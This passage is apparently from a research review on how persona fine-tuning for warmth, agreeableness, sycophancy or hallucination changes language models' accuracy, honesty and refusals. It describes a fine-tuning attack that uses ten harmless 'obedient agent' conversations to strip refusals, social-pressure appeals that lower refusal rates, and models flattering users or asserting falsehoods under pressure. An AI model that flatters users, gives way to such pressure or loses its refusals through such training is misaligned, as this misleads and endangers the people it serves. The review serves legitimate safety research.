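In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues say that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models. The average increase was below 10 points on each of the four tasks, and the article doesn't explain how they arrived at the range.

It probably describes the worse combinations of model, task and message. The models differed a lot. In a chart of the change in performance for three of them, the scale runs to 6 pp for GPT-4o, 10 pp for Llama-70b and 25 pp for Qwen-32b. Sadness and wrong beliefs in users' messages raise even the averages above 10 pp. For a plain factual question to a typical model in the study, 7.43 pp is the better estimate, and a developer using a model like GPT-4o might see a smaller change.

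In the university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) changed the range again, writing that training chatbots to sound warmer makes them "up to 30% less accurate". This gives only the top of the range and doesn't distinguish percentage points from percent. For example, a model whose accuracy falls 7.43 percentage points from 80% is about 9% less accurate in relative terms.

### What the controls rule out

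To see whether the training had damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. Scores held up, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 percentage points on MMLU. For the four larger models, this rules out a general loss of knowledge or arithmetic skill, but it doesn't explain why they did worse on medical questions. The tests differed in format as well as content, since the models answered MMLU with a letter and MedQA with a conversational reply. Giving the warm models MedQA with its original answer options would have separated the effects of format and content. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is still unknown which features of a task trigger the loss of accuracy.

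Warm and original models refused AdvBench's harmful requests at similar rates. This matters most for Disinfo, where a refusal counts as a correct answer, so a model that had stopped refusing would have made more errors. But AdvBench consists of direct requests, so we can infer little from this result about how the models respond when a user disguises a request or argues with a refusal.

Warm replies were shorter than the originals, and a shorter reply might leave out the correct answer. In the regression, each extra 100 characters went with 0.32 pp fewer errors. The warm replies were 143 characters shorter, which accounts for about 0.5 pp, and including length in the regression lowered the estimate for warmth training from 7.43 to 6.99 pp. The regression doesn't capture how the characters are used. If a warm reply opens with two sentences of sympathy, its factual part is shorter than its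 total length suggests.

The most important control is cold training, in which Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on neutral rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. So for these three models, neither the choice of conversations nor fine-tuning itself explains the warm models' extra errors. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold text by removing the warmth from the warm text. If so, any fact it dropped while writing the warm text is also missing from the cold data, yet the cold models still made fewer errors.

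Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold texts may differ in more than warmth, and the preprint shows one such difference. The cold prompt also includes an instruction to write "information-focused" messages that deliver facts efficiently. Learning to do this may make a model more accurate than one with no style training, which might be why the cold Llama-70b improved on its original. If so, comparing the warm model with the cold one would overstate the harm of warmth, but comparing it with the original would not. The warm and cold versions of GPT-4o also differed in their training settings. OpenAI's service hides the learning rate, and Ibrahim and colleagues had to use a lower setting for the cold version because its training was unstable.

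Llama-8b and Mistral-Small had no cold version. Llama-8b was the only model whose MMLU score fell, so it is the one most likely to have been damaged by fine-tuning itself.

Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues put the warmth instructions in a system prompt for Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o, without changing the models' weights. Errors rose again, but the increase was smaller and less consistent. When the user's message contained a wrong belief, performance fell by up to 14 percentage points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. The effect can therefore occur without warmth training. But the system prompt, like the rewriting prompt, includes instructions to validate users' feelings and offer "gentle comfort" with challenging information. Some of the accommodation may come from following these instructions, and a definition of warmth without validation might reduce performance less.

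### An objection from a neutral control

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues objected in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the study lacks a neutral control. Models may lose accuracy because the training conversations differ from the test questions (distribution shift), and tone may have little to do with it.

Shi and colleagues rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made several versions of it. The "no-tone" version keeps the original responses. The warm version has them rewritten with Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth prompt. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version for one epoch. The table gives the change from the untrained model, in percentage points of accuracy, on the four datasets that the two studies share. (On MASK, the source of the Disinfo prompts,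 the score is for honesty under pressure.)

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, no-tone | Llama-3.1-8B, warm | Qwen3-8B, no-tone | Qwen3-8B, warm | DeepSeek-R1 8B, no-tone | DeepSeek-R1 8B, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MASK | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

The warm models did at least as well as the no-tone models in eight of the twelve comparisons. In the other four they did worse by 1 to 4 percentage points, which could be chance on 500 questions. Training on the same conversations without the warm tone also caused losses, so a developer who saw only the warm models' results would wrongly blame those losses on warmth. This is a serious objection to Ibrahim and colleagues' results for small models, because they ran no control on those models.

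Shi and colleagues trained no model above 8 billion parameters and note that their results may not generalize to larger ones. The cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o show that training on ShareGPT conversations needn't reduce accuracy at that scale. These results are compatible if almost any fine-tuning of this kind reduces accuracy in small models, but mainly warm training does so in larger ones. Shi and colleagues also used ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, which may have caused more general damage.

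The no-tone data is also not a perfect control. It contains the unedited responses that ChatGPT users donated, whereas a second model rewrote the responses in the warm data. Rewriting can improve a response whatever the target style, and this might help the warm models enough to hide a harmful effect of warmth. Training a model on responses rewritten in a neutral style would show whether this happens.

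The tests also differ. Shi and colleagues use multiple-choice forms of TruthfulQA and MedQA and require an exact match on TriviaQA, so only the MASK prompts and TriviaQA let the model write anything like a conversational reply. In their sycophancy test, the model reads a profile of a user who holds a particular view, then chooses an answer to a question of philosophy, politics or research opinion. The untrained models picked the user's view 94% to 96% of the time, which leaves almost no room for warmth to make them more sycophantic. Many of these questions also have no agreed answer, so the test doesn't measure whether a model accepts false statements.

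Some of the capability scores also seem to depend on the prompt format. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B solved only 39% of the GSM8K problems, although the older Llama-3-8B solved 64.7% in Li and colleagues' tests. A sample prompt from Shi and colleagues asks for a data object containing only the number, which may keep a small model from working through the problem. The score rose to 64.6% with Ibrahim and colleagues' warm system prompt. Shi and colleagues attribute the increase to the prompt's detailed instructions, which they say gave the model a structure for reasoning.

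The same system prompt provides evidence against their main claim. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 74.3% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA and from 55.0% to 42.6% on MedQA without any fine-tuning, and so without any shift in training data. A simpler prompt that made emotional connection the highest priority lowered TruthfulQA accuracy to 67.7%. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1 to 2 percentage points on these two tests but fell from 73.2% to 62.0% on TriviaQA, where exact-match scoring may penalize correct answers that are worded differently. On this evidence, distribution shift explains much of the change in the small fine-tuned models, but the paper's title goes too far in ruling out warmth as a cause.

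Shi and colleagues also criticize SocioT Warmth, the measure that Ibrahim and colleagues used to choose their checkpoint. They had people rate the empathy of several replies to the same question, then checked whether automatic measures ranked the replies in the same order. SocioT's rankings matched the human rankings 31% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The six other measures matched between 70% and 80% of the time. This is a good reason not to use SocioT to measure empathy. It weakens the original study less, because human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. SocioT measures whether a text sounds like something a friend would say, and a friend's reply can be short and offhand.

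### Training for warmth at a lower cost

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues tried matching both the subject and the tone of the training data to the task. They had GPT-4o write two sets of responses to 4,803 examples from ten datasets that cover mathematics, logic, law, medicine, safety, sycophancy and emotional support. One set is warm throughout. The other, which they call adaptive, is direct for mathematics and law, firm when the user is wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm only for emotional support.

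The warm version now did little harm on most tests, and TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA scores all stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained models. Shi and colleagues conclude that the earlier losses came mainly from the mismatch between training data and tests. But accuracy may also have held up because the new training changed the models less. The new dataset is less than a third of the size of the old one, and at 32 examples per update it gives about 150 updates, against about 500 for the ShareGPT data. The models also gained less warmth. On a five-point scale of empathy in counselling replies, Llama-3.1-8B rose by 0.81 after the warm ShareGPT training but by only 0.14 after the new training, and Qwen3-8B fell by 0.39.

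MASK is the exception, and it is the most relevant to whether tone matters. Its prompts pressure the model to assert something false, for example by asking for a persuasive article on how NASA staged the moon landing.

| Model | Untrained | Warm responses | Adaptive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68 | 55 | 62 |

The warm models scored 9 to 23 pp lower than the untrained ones and 7 to 29 pp lower than the adaptive ones across all three cases. The warm and adaptive models were trained on the same user prompts with the same settings, and GPT-4o wrote both sets of responses, so distribution shift can't easily explain the difference between them. MASK has only 125 prompts here, so a difference of 7 pp could be chance, but those of 15 and 29 pp probably aren't. They suggest that uniform warmth reduces honesty when a user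 pushes for a falsehood, even though the study was meant to show that warmth isn't to blame. On the multiple-choice tests, where the user doesn't push for any answer, the adaptive models had no advantage.

Shi and colleagues also tested the models with a sentence of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation before or after the questions. On the factual tests, the warm models did not consistently lose more accuracy than the untrained ones, contrary to what Ibrahim and colleagues' finding would predict. On TriviaQA, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B lost 4 percentage points and its warm version 5, while the untrained DeepSeek model lost 4 and its warm version 1. However, these warm models had received the lighter, task-matched training, and the figures combine all four emotions, whereas only sadness made a difference in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

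They also trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning, with a judge model rewarding empathetic replies. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 percentage points and its GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores stayed the same. This was a single run, but the stable reasoning and weaker recall resemble what Ibrahim and colleagues found with SFT.

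Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, changed the user's side of the training conversations instead. They argue that warm replies in ordinary chat data nearly always comply with the user, because the user gives the model no reason to stay warm while holding its position. So they had GPT-4o rewrite the users in ShareGPT conversations to be low in agreeableness (skeptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure) and the model's responses to be warm and calming. They compared training on this data with training on warm responses to ordinary users, generated with Ibrahim and colleagues' procedure, in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

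Cheung and Yang measured harmful output rather than factual accuracy. Ordinary warmth training raised the jailbreak success rate in two of their four models. AdvBench refusals did not change in the original study, but Cheung and Yang used smaller models, a learning rate twenty times as high and five epochs instead of two. Their paired rewriting lowered the jailbreak rate and the rate of harmful responses in all four models, which still scored as warmer than the untrained ones on SocioT. MMLU scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points. Rewriting only the user messages also improved safety but left two of the models less warm than before.

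Cheung and Yang's evidence has two weaknesses. Only three of the eight comparisons with ordinary warm training are significant after their correction for multiple tests, and all three are in Llama-3.1-8B or SmolLM3-3B. The scoring also counts a reply as safe if it contains one of about thirty phrases such as "I'm sorry". Asked for instructions for torture, their model said it was really sorry but didn't understand, and offered to help if the user would explain. That reply would count as a refusal, although a more persistent user might well get an answer. Training a model on sympathetic, calming replies is likely to make it say "I'm sorry" more often, whether or not it becomes safer.

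Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIGS* that many sycophancy tests push developers toward the wrong remedy, because they count any acknowledgment of a user's feelings against the model and so reward coldness. Their example is a user who believes the Earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A model that agrees is sycophantic, but one that lectures on physics and ignores the humiliation also fails the user. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios in which a simulated user presses a model over five messages, and a judge model scores sycophancy and emotional support separately. The eight widely used models they tested either gave in under sustained pressure or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold.

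The criticism doesn't affect Ibrahim and colleagues' error rates, which count only wrong answers, but it does apply to the cold models as a solution. They were more accurate than the warm ones, but nobody measured how well they served a sad user in other respects. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, and leave open whether this would preserve both qualities. The adaptive data and the rewritten users are early attempts at something similar.

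### Warmth compared with agreeableness

Li and colleagues found that models trained for high agreeableness usually scored higher on reasoning tests than models trained for low agreeableness. The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Li and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Agreeableness, from the Big Five | Warmth, from a theory of social perception |
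| Training text | 10,000 short social dialogues per trait level | 3,667 rewritten responses to real requests, including factual and technical ones |
| Opposite style | Hostile or dismissive | Direct, concise and neutral |
| Tests | Reasoning and knowledge, mostly multiple-choice | Factual questions with free-text answers |
| User's message | The question alone | The question alone, or with a feeling, a relationship, stakes or a wrong belief |
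| Main comparison | High against low | Warm against original |

The results mostly agree where the tests overlap. Warm models largely kept their GSM8K and MMLU scores, so warmth did not harm reasoning in the larger models. Both warm and agreeable models scored lower than their originals on TruthfulQA. All ten of Li and colleagues' 70B SFT models did worse on that test, so the agreeable model's loss fits Shi and colleagues' point that training on casual conversation reduces accuracy somewhat, whatever the style. The clearest difference is on GSM8K, where the 70B agreeable model beat its original and the warm models didn't improve, though the test-time instruction may account for some of the agreeable model's lead.

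Much of the remaining difference between these findings comes from the opposite style used for comparison. Warm models are less accurate than cold ones, but agreeable models are more accurate than low-agreeableness ones, even on TruthfulQA. The cold models learned from replies that GPT-4o had made as efficient as possible, while Li and colleagues' disagreeable model learned from replies that insult the speaker or refuse help, which is poor preparation for answering questions.

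Agreeableness and warmth also only partly overlap. Both involve compassion, but Ibrahim and colleagues' recipe adds explicit validation and the intimacy of a close friend. The agreeable replies are friendly responses to social remarks and don't answer factual questions. Cheung and Yang's results involve agreeableness but don't fill this gap, because their main experiments test how a model learns to treat disagreeable users while staying warm itself. They chose low agreeableness after training Llama-3.1-8B on ten sets of dialogues, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and finding that the low-agreeableness set gave the lowest jailbreak rate.

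The largest gap in the evidence on agreeableness is that Li and colleagues' tests include no users who assert something false. An agreeable person tends to go along with others, so an agreeable model seems most likely to fail when a user is wrong and says so. In the warmth study, the difference between warm and original models grew from about 7 to 11 percentage points when users stated a wrong belief. In Shi and colleagues' task-matched training, uniform warmth did the clearest harm on prompts that press for a falsehood. An agreeable model's lead on reasoning tests is not evidence that it would do better under these conditions.

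## Training models to flatter or invent facts, and the effect on refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training text contains nothing harmful and teaches no particular personality. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on the kind of data a business might use to customize a model. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which does the same for questions about images. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

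| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | Llama-2-7B-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | not applicable | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset comes with its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues used both before and after training.

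Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss worse, but extra passes through the data did not always. These effects make it harder to compare trait studies that used different settings, such as Cheung and Yang's and Ibrahim and colleagues'.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. Mixing refusals into the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 250 added examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused AdvBench requests about as often as the originals, possibly because their training data also included refusals.

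Harmless fine-tuning also weakens safety in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K math problems substantially weakened their safety, though less than training on harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds the same problem in models that take audio input, and concludes that they still detect harmful requests but refuse them less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a refusal mechanism near the model's output, which would explain why safety is easy to lose and to restore.

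A trait can be said to weaken refusals only if training for it reduces refusals more than neutral training of the same kind and amount would. This also applies to claims about jailbreaks of MBTI-typed models.

### Ten conversations with an obedient character

In one experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote ten training conversations to give a model the personality of AOA, short for Absolutely Obedient Agent. In some the model restates this identity, and in others it says it is the user's obedient agent and then carries out a request, such as writing something funny about cats. None of the ten contains anything harmful, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged them.

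After ten passes through these conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. Llama-2 reached 72.1% after five passes. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples had about the same effect, producing a rate of 88.8%, and cost less than $0.20.

The rise is far larger than the one Alpaca caused, so training for obedience seems to do much more harm than training for generic helpfulness. But the amounts of training differ, and the obedient models were tested with the system prompt that introduces the AOA character and with instructions that addressed them as AOA. The starting models refused everything under the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the result. The training may have taught the models to play the obedient character when prompted to. The same uncertainty applies to Li and colleagues' models, which also received their trait instruction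 at test time.

### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues studied three undesirable traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, computed from a model's answers to the same questions under two opposing system prompts. *Steering at the Source* (2026) prints such prompts. In a pair for evil, one prompt tells the model to show malice and focus on causing suffering, and the other tells it to be ethical and helpful.

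Chen and colleagues found that a shift in a model's activations along the vector can predict how its behavior will change, which would let a developer catch an unwanted trait during training. A developer can also suppress the trait, either by subtracting the vector from the activations while the model writes or by preventative steering.

In preventative steering, the trainer adds the sycophancy vector while the model trains on sycophantic text, then removes it after training. This can work because training changes the weights only as much as needed to reproduce the training text. If the added vector already pushes the model toward flattery, the weights change less, and without the vector the model is less sycophantic than ordinary training would have made it.

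Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, put this into a simple formula. Let a be the amount of the trait that the weights themselves supply, a₀ its value before training, a† the amount that the training text calls for, and β the amount that the trainer adds. Training then roughly minimizes

J(a) = (w/2)·(a + β − a†)² + (ρ/2)·(a − a₀)²

where w is the pull of the training text and ρ is the weights' resistance to change. Setting the derivative to zero gives

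a = [ w·(a† − β) + ρ·a₀ ] / (w + ρ)

so the weights end up with wβ/(w + ρ) less of the trait than they would without the addition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a₀ is 0, a† is 10, w is 3 and ρ is 1. Ordinary training takes the model to 7.5. With β at 4 it reaches only 4.5. A negative β does the reverse and leaves the model with more of the trait. Wang and colleagues offer this as an approximation to explain the direction of the effect. A real model has many ways to fit its training text and need not follow it.

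*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applies similar reasoning but uses instructions in the training prompts instead of vectors. It trained Gemma 2B Instruct on mathematics conversations in which the user's solution was always correct, and the model learned to confirm users' solutions even when they were wrong. Telling the model during training that the user is right generally reduced this habit at test time, when the instruction was absent, but telling it to praise the user did not.

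### Learning true facts can also make a model invent others

A model can start inventing facts even when its training text contains no false statements. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after the end of its training data, each phrased as 20 question-and-answer conversations. They expected a side effect because the model has little basis for telling a new true fact from an invented one. It might learn the facts, or it might learn to assert things it is unsure of.

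Training raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more on unrelated questions. Chen and Arditi then compared the two ways of using the vector, each at the strength that returned hallucination to its level before training (about 20 on a scale of 0 to 100). Accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% when they subtracted the vector as the model wrote, but only to 79% with preventative steering. Preventative steering also preserved MMLU scores, which subtraction lowered considerably.

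Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data, which doesn't induce the traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell to nearly zero, below their levels in the original model, and MMLU scores hardly changed. These results suggest that preventative steering could be used as a precaution in any fine-tuning job with little loss of capability, though they measured capability only on MMLU and the new facts, and did not test refusal.

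### An audit of preventative steering

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, each on data showing either sycophancy or hallucination. The steering strength c ranged from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3. Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed the trait in 89% to 100% of cases, compared with 4% to 34% for the original models.

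Attack success in the table is each model's score on HarmBench, where lower is safer.

| Model | Trait in the training data | Attack success at c = 0 | Attack success at c = 3 | Trait expression at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
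| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Without steering (c = 0), models trained to invent facts carried out 43 to 53 percentage points more harmful requests than the same models trained to flatter. Any harm common to all fine-tuning should largely cancel out in this comparison, so most of the difference must come from the content of the data. A model trained to invent facts may learn to answer when it should admit that it can't, and this habit may carry over to requests it should refuse. Tang and colleagues don't test this idea. They also don't report attack success rates for the original models or for models trained on neutral data, so their results don't show how much damage the sycophancy data did on its own.

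Adding the hallucination vector during training undid much of the damage. Attack success fell by 39 to 85 percentage points, and StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to give no credit for jailbreaks that yield empty answers, showed the same decline. Most of the drop came at strengths up to 1.25, where the models still hallucinated in more than 96% of cases. Tang and colleagues conclude that the vector affects refusal more strongly than it affects hallucination. The hallucination measure may have exaggerated this difference, because a score near 100% can stay there even as the underlying tendency weakens. Tang and colleagues also steered only one layer. Chen and Arditi steered every layer and returned hallucination to its original level at a strength of 1.25, though their training data elicited much less hallucination.

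The results were less favorable on XSTest, where Tang and colleagues counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. As steering increased, compliance levelled off at roughly 25% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B and 37% to 43% for Qwen2.5-14B, while scores on the other two benchmarks approached zero. The study did not report how often the models refused XSTest's harmless requests, so part of the improvement could come from the models refusing more requests of every kind. The models can't be refusing everything, because they still invented answers to most of the hallucination questions. The main evidence against general damage is that MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series and the replies remained coherent.

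With sycophancy, the effects were smaller and the benchmarks gave conflicting results. Tang and colleagues single out Llama-3.1-8B as the exception because steering suppressed sycophancy best in that model, yet attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. But its compliance with XSTest's harmful requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. All the HarmBench percentages they report to one decimal place are consistent with a test of 159 requests. If the test was that size, successes rose from 13 to 19, which could easily be chance. Qwen2.5-14B's results are more concerning because its compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, though its HarmBench attack success ended where it started.

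Each point in the audit comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals, and the layers for the 14B model are scaled from the 7B model's. The large effects of hallucination appear in all three models, so they are unlikely to be noise. Determining the direction of the small effects of sycophancy would require repeated runs. The audit also does not establish whether preventative steering is safer than subtracting the vector at inference, because Tang and colleagues ran the safety benchmarks only on models steered during training.

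### Whether a less flattering model refuses more

If a model helps with harmful requests because of a tendency to please users, reducing that tendency should strengthen its refusals. To test this, Wang and colleagues started with the base versions of Qwen3.5-2B, 9B and 35B-A3B, which have not been instruction-tuned.

The researchers found the sycophancy direction with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Each model wrote a sycophantic and an independent answer to the same 1,400 requests, and the researchers picked the feature whose activity differed most between the two. The requests covered seven situations, including bad plans, false premises, faulty reasoning and harmful requests. A sycophantic answer to a harmful request complies with it, so the feature may capture some willingness to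 do harm as well as flattery.

Next, Wang and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 Alpaca examples while adding the feature's direction at various strengths β. After removing the direction, they counted sycophantic answers to 400 new prompts, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, and refusals of 296 clearly harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark.

At β = 5, the 35B model gave 131 sycophantic answers out of 400, compared with 345 after ordinary training, while its refusals rose only from 237 to 242 out of 296. The 2B model's sycophancy rate fell by 43 percentage points and its refusal rate by 7.1. A negative β made the models more sycophantic but hardly changed their refusals. Adding random directions from the same dictionary sometimes improved refusals at least as much as adding the sycophancy feature did. So sycophancy and refusal seem largely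 separate on plain harmful requests, which fits the small and mixed effects of sycophancy steering in the audit.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the harmful requests, adding a sentence or two of social pressure to the end of each. In one version, the user says the model is the only assistant that really understands them and asks it not to lecture or refuse. The others appeal to trust, dependence or disappointment. The table shows the share of requests refused. "Feature added" means training with a positive β, set to 10, 80 and 30 for the three models in order of size.

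| Model | Training | Plain request | Request with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| 2B | Ordinary | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 2B | Feature added | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | None | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 9B | Ordinary | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 9B | Feature added | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B | None | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| 35B | Ordinary | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| 35B | Feature added | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Before training, all three models refused more often under pressure, possibly because a user who begs a model not to refuse makes the request look bad. After ordinary training on the sycophantic answers, pressure instead lowered the two larger models' refusal rates by 13 and 16 percentage points.

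Half of the training data was Alpaca, which Qi and colleagues showed can weaken refusals on its own. Wang and colleagues have no model trained only on Alpaca, but the plain requests are a partial substitute because general damage should show up there too. Ordinary training lowered the 9B and 35B models' refusal rates by 8 to 9 percentage points on plain requests and by 25 to 28 points under pressure. The additional drop of 17 to 19 points is a rough estimate of the effect of learned flattery, and it appeared only when the user made an appeal that a flatterer would try to satisfy.

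Adding the feature in training recovered 57% of the refusals lost under pressure in the 9B model and 95% in the 35B model. On requests that both versions of a model refused when asked plainly, the version trained with the feature gave harmful answers under pressure 12 to 23 percentage points less often than the ordinary version. The 95% intervals for this difference exclude zero at all three model sizes.

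Those intervals capture uncertainty from the choice of requests but not from the choice of models. Wang and colleagues ran only one training seed, and they describe the revised settings behind the pressure results as exploratory. Their comparison under pressure also includes no random directions, so another disturbance of the same size might have worked as well.

The 2B model's results were inconsistent. With β at 5, it refused plain requests less often than after ordinary training, but with β at 10 its refusal rate on them was 34 pp higher than after ordinary training, a larger gain than it made under pressure. This contradicts the conclusion that the benefit is specific to pressure. The strong addition may have made this small model more likely to refuse requests in general, and testing that would require harmless requests.

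### How far a trained trait spreads

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow task. In the best-known case, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security holes, and the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether this kind of spread can be predicted. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, either to flatter or to give unsafe advice. The sycophancy data covers legal or medical questions. In one training item, a user believes that a company should answer a cease-and-desist letter by sending all its confidential information. The model learns to tell him that he is absolutely right and to suggest including internal memos without consulting a lawyer.

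Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate across six orders of magnitude, along with other settings, to get models that had learned the trait to very different degrees. For each they measured p(in), the share of replies that show the trait in the subject of the training data, and p(out), the share in another subject. They then fitted the line

Φ⁻¹(p(out)) = α + b · Φ⁻¹(p(in))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. This stretches the ends of the scale, where a rise from 95% to 99% represents a bigger change than one from 50% to 54%. The slope b shows how strongly the trait spreads as the model learns it better. As an invented example, with b at 0.6 and α at −0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 31% of the time. At 95% on medicine, it would reach 69% on repairs.

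For sycophancy the line was approximately p(out) = p(in), so a model that endorses 60% of users' mistaken beliefs about law will endorse about 60% of their mistaken beliefs about finance, security or sport. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the model's average. For unsafe advice the median was 0.67, and 7 of the 50 predictions were worse than guessing the average.

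Sycophancy probably spreads so completely because the prompts are similar across subjects. In both published sycophancy examples, a user gives a name, states a mistaken belief and receives enthusiastic agreement. The test prompts for finance and sport probably follow the same pattern, since they come from the same source. If so, a model could learn the single rule "agree with whatever this user believes" without knowing anything about the subject. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether the flattering models also refused fewer harmful requests or flattered in other ways, such as by praising a bad poem.

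*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Models trained on an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character in one subject kept it in others, such as health, career advice and car maintenance. Sycophancy and hallucination were strong, and evil was weaker. Sycophancy may spread easily because fine-tuning strengthens a tendency the model acquired early in pretraining. Consistent with this, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors extracted early in pretraining still steer the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

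The measured rate of unsafe advice depends heavily on how replies are judged. Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 replies with their own rubric and with the one from Betley and colleagues' study, and found 25.4% unsafe with the first and 4.3% with the second. The straight-line relation held under both rubrics, so it is better established than any single rate of misbehavior.

Developers have few ways to confine a trait to one subject. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and LoRA barely changed the slope, so they reduced the spread mainly by teaching the trait less well. For unsafe advice, updating only the last three layers worked better. On one pair of subjects, medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.37 with this method and 0.63 when training updated only the first three layers. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. If a legal assistant has learned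 to agree with its clients' mistakes, its developer should therefore expect it to do the same when they ask about their health or savings.

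## Comparing ready-made personality models on jailbreaks, bias and privacy

Researchers can also study personality without training anything. They download models that others have trained toward different characters, measure each model's traits, and check whether the traits correlate with safety scores. The main study of this kind, an early one, is *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It compared 32 models of about 7 billion parameters, one English and one Chinese model for each of the sixteen MBTI types, and reported that more extraverted, intuitive and feeling models are easier to jailbreak.

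An MBTI type has four letters, one from each of these pairs:

- **Extraversion (E) or introversion (I):** drawing energy from company or from time alone.
- **Sensing (S) or intuition (N):** attending to concrete detail or to patterns and possibilities.
- **Thinking (T) or feeling (F):** deciding by impersonal logic or by values and people's feelings.
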